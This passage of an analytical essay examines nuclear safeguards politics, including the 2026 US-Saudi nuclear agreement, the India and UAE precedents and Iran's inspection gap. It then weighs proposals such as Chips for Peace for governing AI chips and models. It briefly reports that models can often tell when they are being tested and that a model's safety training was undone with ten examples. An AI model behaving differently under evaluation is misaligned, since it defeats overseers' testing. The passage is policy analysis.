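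Gibbons also warns that declining American influence and resentment over the slow pace of disarmament threaten the system, and that China has shown little interest in taking over from the United States. Her argument concerns American power in general, including trade, aid and military protection. This helps explain how the rules could become stricter in the 1990s, when the United States had no rival great power but sold few reactors.

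### Who sells reactors and enriched fuel now

In January 2025 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, published figures on recent reactor construction and enrichment capacity in *The Path to a New Era for Nuclear Energy*.

| Supplier | Reactors begun since 2017, by origin of design | Share of world enrichment capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 23 | 40% |
| China | 25 | 15% |
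| Urenco (Britain, Germany and the Netherlands) | none | 33% |
| Orano (France) | none | 12% |
| All others | 4 | under 1% |

Nearly all the Chinese reactors are in China, so the first column overstates China's role as an exporter. China has exported power reactors only to Pakistan. Russia dominates reactor exports. The *World Nuclear Industry Status Report* for 2024 counted 20 Russian-supplied reactors under construction in seven other countries, including Turkey, Egypt and India. The only other supplier building abroad was the French company EDF, with two reactors in Britain.

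The United States no longer dominates the trade in either enriched uranium or reactors. Its main commercial enrichment plant, in New Mexico, belongs to Urenco. American nuclear power stations have relied on Russia for part of their fuel, and Congress has passed a law to end those imports from 2028. Westinghouse, which sells the main American reactor design, the AP1000, belongs to two Canadian companies, Cameco and Brookfield.

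The United States has kept some control over other countries' sales. South Korea's export reactor is based on an American design, so American rules still affect where Korean companies can sell it. But a buyer that chooses a Russian, Chinese or French reactor can avoid American conditions almost entirely.

### The exemption for India in 2008

In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made comprehensive safeguards a condition of supply. In September 2008 the group exempted India after the United States lobbied intensely for it. India had never joined the NPT and had tested several more weapons in 1998.

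In return, India separated its civil nuclear plants from its military ones and opened the civil plants to IAEA inspection, including 14 of its 22 power reactors. It reaffirmed its moratorium on nuclear testing and later adopted an Additional Protocol, which critics regard as a weak version, according to the Arms Control Association. President George W. Bush's administration argued that the agreement would put more of India's nuclear industry under inspection and strengthen a partnership with a large democracy.

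Opponents objected that imported uranium would let India keep its own scarce uranium for bombs. Indian diplomats had made the same argument in 1956, when they wanted the IAEA to refuse help to countries with military programmes. The exemption also showed other countries that a government could stay outside the treaty, build weapons and eventually get most of the benefits of membership.

The Bush administration had expected the deal to bring orders for American reactors, but no American company has sold one to India since. Russia has, so the United States used its influence in the suppliers' group to open a market that benefited a competitor. The group decides by consensus, and Washington could still change its rules in 2008 mainly because the other members did not want to quarrel with the most powerful one, not because of the American share of the reactor trade.

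### What the United Arab Emirates gave up in 2009

By contrast, the United Arab Emirates promised in its agreement with the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel on its territory, and it accepted the Additional Protocol. American officials came to call the ban the "gold standard".

The Emirates then bought four reactors from South Korea for about $20 billion, to be built at Barakah. They still needed good relations with Washington because the Korean design used American technology. They also wanted to show that an Arab country could have nuclear power without alarming its neighbours. They gave up little by accepting the ban, since buying fuel for four reactors is cheaper than making it.

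The Emirates therefore accepted the strictest terms in any American agreement for their own reasons, not because a dominant American supplier imposed them. They can also reopen the agreement if another country in the region gets better terms, so they have a direct interest in what Saudi Arabia has now obtained.

### How the Saudi agreement came about

Saudi Arabia approved a national plan in 2017 that included two large power reactors. It sought bids from Russia's Rosatom, the China National Nuclear Corporation, EDF of France and KEPCO of South Korea. In 2023 its energy minister said Saudi Arabia intended to develop the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", including enriched uranium for export. The country has no enrichment plant, and a joint report by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency described its known uranium deposits as "severely uneconomic" to mine.

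Saudi Arabia's record with inspectors is short. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy* (2009) records that the country signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement in 2005. The agreement came with a protocol for countries that have little nuclear material, which suspended most of the usual checks. Saudi Arabia gave up that protocol only in 2024, after repeated requests from the IAEA. The Arms Control Association finds no evidence that the country has broken its NPT obligations. But Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible".

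American and Saudi officials talked for more than a decade. Earlier rounds stalled because the United States wanted Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol and a ban on enrichment and reprocessing, and Saudi Arabia refused both. In November 2025 President Donald Trump's administration told Congress that it would no longer insist on the protocol. A law passed for the 2020 budget year normally required the protocol for new 123 agreements, but the president could waive this requirement by sending Congress a report explaining why. The two countries' energy ministers finished signing the agreement on 22 July 2026.

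The Saudi agreement lasts 30 years and envisages AP1000 reactors worth tens of billions of dollars, according to The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). Saudi Arabia agrees to work with "qualified suppliers". The list of these suppliers favours American companies but can include foreign ones if both governments consent.

### The separate safeguards agreement

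The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a bilateral safeguards agreement in place of the Additional Protocol, and IAEA inspectors would carry it out. It applies only at "covered sites", the places where American and Saudi organisations cooperate under the 123 agreement. Saudi Arabia's comprehensive safeguards continue to apply to nuclear material everywhere in the country.

| | Comprehensive safeguards alone | With an Additional Protocol | With the US-Saudi agreement |
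|---|---|---|---|
| Access at short notice | Limited | 24 hours, or 2 if inspectors are on site | The same notice, at covered sites only |
| Centrifuge workshops and research without nuclear material | No routine access | Yes | At covered sites only |
| Uranium mines and mills | No | Yes | Apparently not, if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
| Undeclared places | Special inspections, almost never used | Complementary access | Nothing added |
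| Environmental samples | Where inspectors already have access | At particular locations, and over wide areas if the Board approves the method | At particular locations on covered sites |

Within 180 days, Saudi Arabia would have to describe each building on a covered site and its contents, report relevant imports and exports, and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. It would update this information every year. If a visit to a covered site left a question open, the two governments would consult the IAEA about how to resolve it, without promising inspectors access to any other location.

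At covered sites, inspectors would therefore have almost the same powers as under an Additional Protocol, but the agreement is weaker elsewhere. Inspectors would closely monitor an American-built enrichment plant, but a secret workshop copying its machines would be no easier to find than Iraq's calutrons were. In its assessment, the administration says the agreement gives added confidence against the "diversion" of material, which was the problem the old safeguards already addressed.

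### Enrichment in Saudi Arabia

The 123 agreement would allow enrichment only after the two governments had spent two years jointly studying whether it makes commercial sense and had then agreed in writing. The limit would be 5% uranium-235, which could rise to 20% after a second study.

Those limits sound far from the 90% of weapons-grade uranium, but most of the work comes at the beginning. Suppose a plant starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste. For each kilogram of uranium-235 in the product, it needs roughly:

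- 144 separative work units to reach 5%
- 192 units to reach 20%
- 214 units to reach 90%

At 5%, a plant has done two-thirds of the work, and at 20% nine-tenths. The same plant could also switch purposes. One large enough to fuel a single big reactor does about 100,000 units a year:

100,000 ÷ 214 ≈ 467 kg of uranium-235

That is enough for more than eighteen bombs by the IAEA's measure. Inspectors would see such a switch at a site under safeguards, so the danger is greatest if the government expels them or builds a second plant in secret.

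Press reports describe a "black box", a plant that Americans would build and run without letting Saudi staff see the centrifuges. The 123 agreement rules out handing over centrifuge designs. The Arms Control Association replies that knowledge could leak during the study or through the Saudi regulator, and that a future government could seize the plant. War is another risk, and the IAEA (2026) reported in its June statement that a drone strike on 17 May 2026 had damaged an electrical installation at Barakah and forced the station to use diesel generators.

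Two letters that accompany the agreement remain secret. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium by itself or with another supplier after ten years if the study goes against an American-built plant. The secret letters may contain that term, and if they do, the bilateral safeguards might not cover the resulting plant.

### Would a refusal hand the sale to others?

The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) presents the deal as good for American jobs and exports and as upholding the "highest standards" of non-proliferation. Supporters add that Saudi Arabia will build reactors anyway, and that Russia or China would set looser conditions. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, predicts that the deal will give the United States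 more influence over the Saudi programme.

The argument is strong for reactors. None of the four original bidders was American. The suppliers' rules require only comprehensive safeguards for a reactor sale, so a Russian or Chinese reactor could come with fewer inspections than an American one. The United States had also insisted on the Additional Protocol for more than ten years without getting it.

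The argument is much weaker for enrichment. Since 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines have called for an Additional Protocol before any sale of enrichment technology. Russia and China are members, and although both cooperate with Saudi Arabia, neither has sold it an enrichment plant. Rosatom earns money from supplying fuel for the life of its reactors, so it has a commercial reason not to help customers make their own fuel. The guidelines are not binding, and while a protocol is pending they allow other safeguards approved by the IAEA's Board. The American government might claim that exception, but the agreement does not commit Saudi Arabia to a protocol later.

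The Arms Control Association's broader objection is that the agreement would set a precedent. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons. If it makes an exception for a partner, Russia and China can do the same for theirs. The Emirates could reopen their agreement, and Iran would have a better argument against accepting the protocol. *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), published by the Association, quotes Trump's own 2020 message to the IAEA, which urged all countries to adopt the protocol.

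Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, is more favourable. At a press conference on 18 November 2026 he called the inspection terms "a very satisfactory outcome" for this specific agreement. He acknowledged that the Additional Protocol gives more access and said he hoped Saudi Arabia might adopt it one day. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* notes that Grossi is running for UN secretary-general and needs the United States at least not to oppose him. His judgement is still defensible if the alternative is comprehensive safeguards alone, but the terms fall short of the Additional Protocol, which the Association uses for comparison.

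The smaller American share helps explain why Riyadh could refuse, but it does not fully explain why Washington gave way on enrichment, which no competitor had offered. Trump wanted export orders. He has also said the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, though the text of the agreement does not mention the accords.

### Where the agreement stands in Congress

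The administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026. It takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless both houses pass a resolution against it, and the president can veto the resolution. House Democrats introduced one in September (Zengerle 2026, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*), and Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced one in the Senate on 15 October.

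On 1 December the two senators said they expected a vote within days. Markey called the agreement "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race" in the Middle East. The resolution was unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled both houses until January. According to the AGSI analysis, published on 3 December, the agreement was expected to enter into force later that month.

Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and the new Congress could still attach conditions to exports, as an earlier Congress did for China. The IAEA's Board must also approve the bilateral safeguards agreement before any nuclear cooperation begins. The two governments had sent the Board the text by mid-November.

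### Inspections in Iran after the attacks

Safeguards in Iran weakened as its government and its enemies stopped cooperating over them. Under a 2015 agreement with the major powers, Iran applied the Additional Protocol and limited its uranium enrichment. Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, although Iran was complying, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. Its comprehensive safeguards remained in force, and inspectors were still measuring its enriched uranium when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

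In its last estimate before the attacks, the IAEA said Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. This contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs by the agency's measure. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran has not said what happened to the uranium.

Access has since worsened. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. A year later, Grossi reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power station. The United States has been at war with Iran since 28 February 2026. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the war has also hit nuclear facilities, but The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* says there have been no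 major strikes on them since 2025.

At the Board's meeting on 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Iran blamed the lack of access on the attacks and the threat of more. It argued that whatever inspectors learned would reach the United States, a member of the Board, and could help it choose targets. That fear has some basis, since the United States has bombed sites that Iran had opened to inspection. But Iran's safeguards agreement does not allow it to suspend inspections because it has been attacked, and Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was a legal obligation.

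By November 2026 the agency, which aims to detect the loss of such material within a month, had been unable to verify Iran's stock for seventeen months. Inspectors had measured the uranium and reported the amount before the attacks. Since then, no government has restored the inspectors' access, either by force or by negotiation.

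## 2023 to 2026: how the case is used in arguments about sharing AI

In 2023 people worried about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) began to cite the history of nuclear safeguards. The UN Secretary-General, the Pope and the leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, were among those who suggested an international body for AI similar to the IAEA. Most said little about how it would work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many treat the IAEA as a model inspectorate, one that could set standards and check compliance without offering anything in return.

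Atoms for Peace offered nuclear technology in exchange for safeguards, and only some of the AI proposals copy that exchange. Others cite the same history to argue against sharing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the NPT and the IAEA as precedents for a "Compute Pause Button", which would block the training of any AI model above a set size.

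The proposals deal with two kinds of goods, AI chips and trained models. AI chips are processors that data centres use by the thousand to train and run models. A trained model's abilities are stored in a long list of numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Proposals for access in return for inspection

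Three papers describe an exchange in some detail. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes both its name and its idea from Eisenhower. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" backed by an International AI Agency. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes building the monitoring into the chips.

| | What countries would get | Who could take part | What they would accept | Who would check |
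|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Subsidised use of leading models, help adapting them, computing capacity or cash | Most states willing to follow the rules, led by the United States and its democratic allies | Safety rules for the most advanced AI, and joint limits on supplying outsiders | Experts from an international body, other members, and powerful states using their own intelligence |
| Belfield | Large quantities of the newest chips | States that the agency finds compliant, probably without China | National rules for the largest training runs, and tracking of chips | The agency, remotely at first and later by visiting data centres |
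| Gomes | Chips with monitoring modules, which could run open-weight models | Potentially any buyer | Signed records of large training runs, and regular check-ins | Regional authorities and an IAEA-like body, using the modules' records |

O'Keefe credits Eisenhower's 1953 speech with laying the foundation for today's nuclear rules. But the speech left out worldwide inspection. Chips for Peace is closer to the bilateral agreements that followed, because under both, a country that broke the rules could lose its supply. O'Keefe's main worry about sharing is that a country might leave the agreement and keep what it had received.

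Suppliers had little leverage over India once they had delivered the heavy water for its CIRUS reactor, and the same would be true of a supplier that handed over a copy of a model's weights. Access to a model that runs in the supplier's data centre is more like reactor fuel, since the supplier can cut it off. Recipients may want the weights so that they can't be cut off.

Belfield's agreement, like the rule nuclear suppliers adopted in 1992, would require a review of a country's whole regulatory system before large sales. It would begin with a chip registry, which would need reports from only six companies. Random audits would follow, then security features in the chips. One feature checks location by sending the chip a coded challenge and timing the reply. A chip 1,000 km further away than its owner had declared would answer about a hundredth of a second late. Suppliers would refuse chips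 to countries outside the system only in the last stage. Belfield defends this slow start by noting that the IAEA's first rules covered only small reactors.

Under Gomes's plan, a chip that missed a check-in would lose some of its capabilities but keep working. This is a very pure form of item-specific safeguarding, since the inspection is built into each chip. It would not cover chips already in use, which lack the check-in modules and will run for years. Buyers might also refuse a chip that a foreign government could switch off.

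### Amodei's comparison

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a looser comparison in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines a coalition of democracies that gains a lead in powerful AI, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Amodei calls this offer "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the passage in *The Hopium Wars*, a critique of the strategy.

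In that passage, the condition for access is political support for the coalition's strategy to promote democracy, and inspection is not mentioned. The comparison therefore fits safeguards less well than it fits the American aims of 1955, which included keeping the West united and forestalling the Soviet Union. Tegmark objects to the race itself, arguing that if the United States races China to build human-level AI, only the machines will win.

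By 2026 Amodei preferred a different comparison for regulation, arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should treat advanced models like aircraft, with mandatory outside testing and the power to block unsafe releases. The essay adds that the strongest systems may soon look more like nuclear material that can be made into weapons, and that stricter measures might then be necessary.

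### American conditions on chip exports

The United States has already tried putting conditions on access to chips. In January 2025 it issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers, capped the computing power that many of them could import, and gave approved data-centre operators easier terms. It withdrew the rule that May. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington research institute, recommended keeping some form of tiers and using chips as leverage in deals with undecided countries. CNAS (2025), another Washington research group, supported data-centre partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, provided that safeguards kept them from overtaking the United States in computing power.

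In August 2025, as Gomes recounts, the US government let the chip companies Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). So governments will clearly bargain for access to American technology. But in these cases Washington has mostly asked for money, alignment or protection of its own lead. Eisenhower's officials had such aims too, but they also wrote inspection rights into the contracts.

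### How scarce the chips are

Advanced AI chips depend on fewer suppliers than most nuclear equipment does. Belfield reports that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. O'Keefe wrote in 2024 that the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90% of advanced AI chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML could build the most advanced machines for printing them. Gomes cites estimates from 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%.

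The American position in chips still differs from its position in enriched uranium in 1955. The US government owned its enrichment plants and could promise fuel without asking anyone. Chips depend on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, so the United States needs the cooperation of both governments, and of Japan and South Korea for other parts of the process. An American offer of chips would depend from the start on an agreement among suppliers. The nuclear exporters did not complete theirs until 1992.

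### What inspectors could count

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that the IAEA's approach lacks its foundation when applied to AI, because inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium but have no comparable way to measure what an AI model can do. A test may show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it cannot prove that the model lacks one, and recent models can often tell when they are being tested. Testing a very capable model may also require testers to match its skill, whereas nuclear inspectors don't have to match the skill of the people they inspect.

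Belfield and Gomes would avoid much of this problem by counting chips and computing work instead. A rough calculation shows what an inspector would look for. Belfield cites 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as the common threshold for extra scrutiny of a training run. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 might manage in practice:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds a day) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

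That is 29,000 chips running for 100 days. Gomes cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be about 5,300 chips, which would need about eighteen months to do the same work. A facility with 29,000 chips is hard to hide, but one successful smuggling ring can supply a substantial share of its chips.

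Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that regulators would also have to revise any limit repeatedly, because better training methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. If the requirement halved every year, about 900 chips could do the same job after five years. The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes far less. Chips are also harder to detect than fissile material, because they are not radioactive.

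Counting chips does not control model weights that are already outside the developer's control. Gomes compares open weights to encryption software rather than centrifuges. The United States tried and failed to restrict exports of encryption software in the 1990s. The safeguards built into open-weight models are also weak. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. By contrast, Turkey would have needed an enrichment plant in 1955 to turn its American reactor fuel into bomb material.

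### How quickly other suppliers catch up

The United States kept its near-monopoly on enriched fuel outside the Soviet bloc for about twenty years, but its lead in AI models is much shorter. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and only months behind the best American models. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open-weight model in January 2025, despite American restrictions on the chips it could buy.

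Anton Leicht, who studies AI policy, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that if a competitor stayed four months behind and published its models, any dangerous ability would reach everyone, including terrorists, four months after the Americans had it. American companies would have only those four months to sell it exclusively. A government offered access to a leading model in return for lasting inspection would then have a reason to wait for the published one.

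Chips give a supplier more time. Belfield notes that buyers cannot usefully stockpile them, because each generation is soon out of date. A country that wants to keep up has to return to the supplier, much as Tarapur's operators had to keep buying fuel. In 2024, Belfield thought China was years, if not decades, from an independent supply chain. But O'Keefe accepts that Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened if China built one and stayed outside the scheme. Nuclear inspection rules took decades to develop, and nobody can be confident that the lead in chips will last that long.

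### Companies and their secrets

Private companies own most of the chips and leading models. A government can regulate a company more readily than a foreign military programme, and O'Keefe's plan relies on this. But governments may be lenient with their most important companies or build advanced AI themselves, and O'Keefe doubts that they would regulate their own projects as strictly as private ones.

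Companies also have secrets to protect, as West German and Japanese firms did when they objected to IAEA inspectors in 1967. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the United States rejected a way of verifying the ban on biological weapons out of concern for proprietary information. Belfield would let inspectors check only randomly chosen chips, to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring. That protects trade secrets but makes the agency more dependent on the monitoring being sound.

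### Who would agree to it

Wasil and colleagues conclude from the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate that sharing benefits encourages countries to join such bodies. The nuclear evidence is more mixed. Access to fuel helped get inspectors into individual plants but seems to have done less to persuade countries to join the NPT. *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a commentary in Harvard's JOLT Digest, supports Chips for Peace but asks what the United States would gain from it and warns that excluded countries could form a rival bloc. It therefore recommends inviting countries that might become technologically independent, even if they are not like-minded.

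Hatz reports a related objection, drawn from the Baruch Plan, that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Critics also say that governments do not agree about the dangers of AI as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. Belfield replies that testing models will produce the missing evidence. Testing may settle what a model can do, but that would not guarantee agreement on a plan, since the Soviet Union understood the bomb in 1946 and still rejected the Baruch Plan.

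Hatz defends the analogy more modestly, arguing that people can draw useful concepts from nuclear history, learn from its mistakes and use it to imagine bold proposals, even where the technologies differ. This is a good reason to study Atoms for Peace, but it gives little support to the claim that the same exchange would work again.

Consent to inspections is harder to obtain for AI than it was for nuclear technology in the 1950s. In 1955, during the negotiations that led to the IAEA, Moscow could agree to give the future agency inspectors because they would visit only the countries it helped. The largest AI training runs take place in the leading countries themselves, so an agency that inspected only the recipients would miss most of what these proposals are meant to control. The United States would have to admit inspectors to its own companies' data centres, and so would China if it joined.
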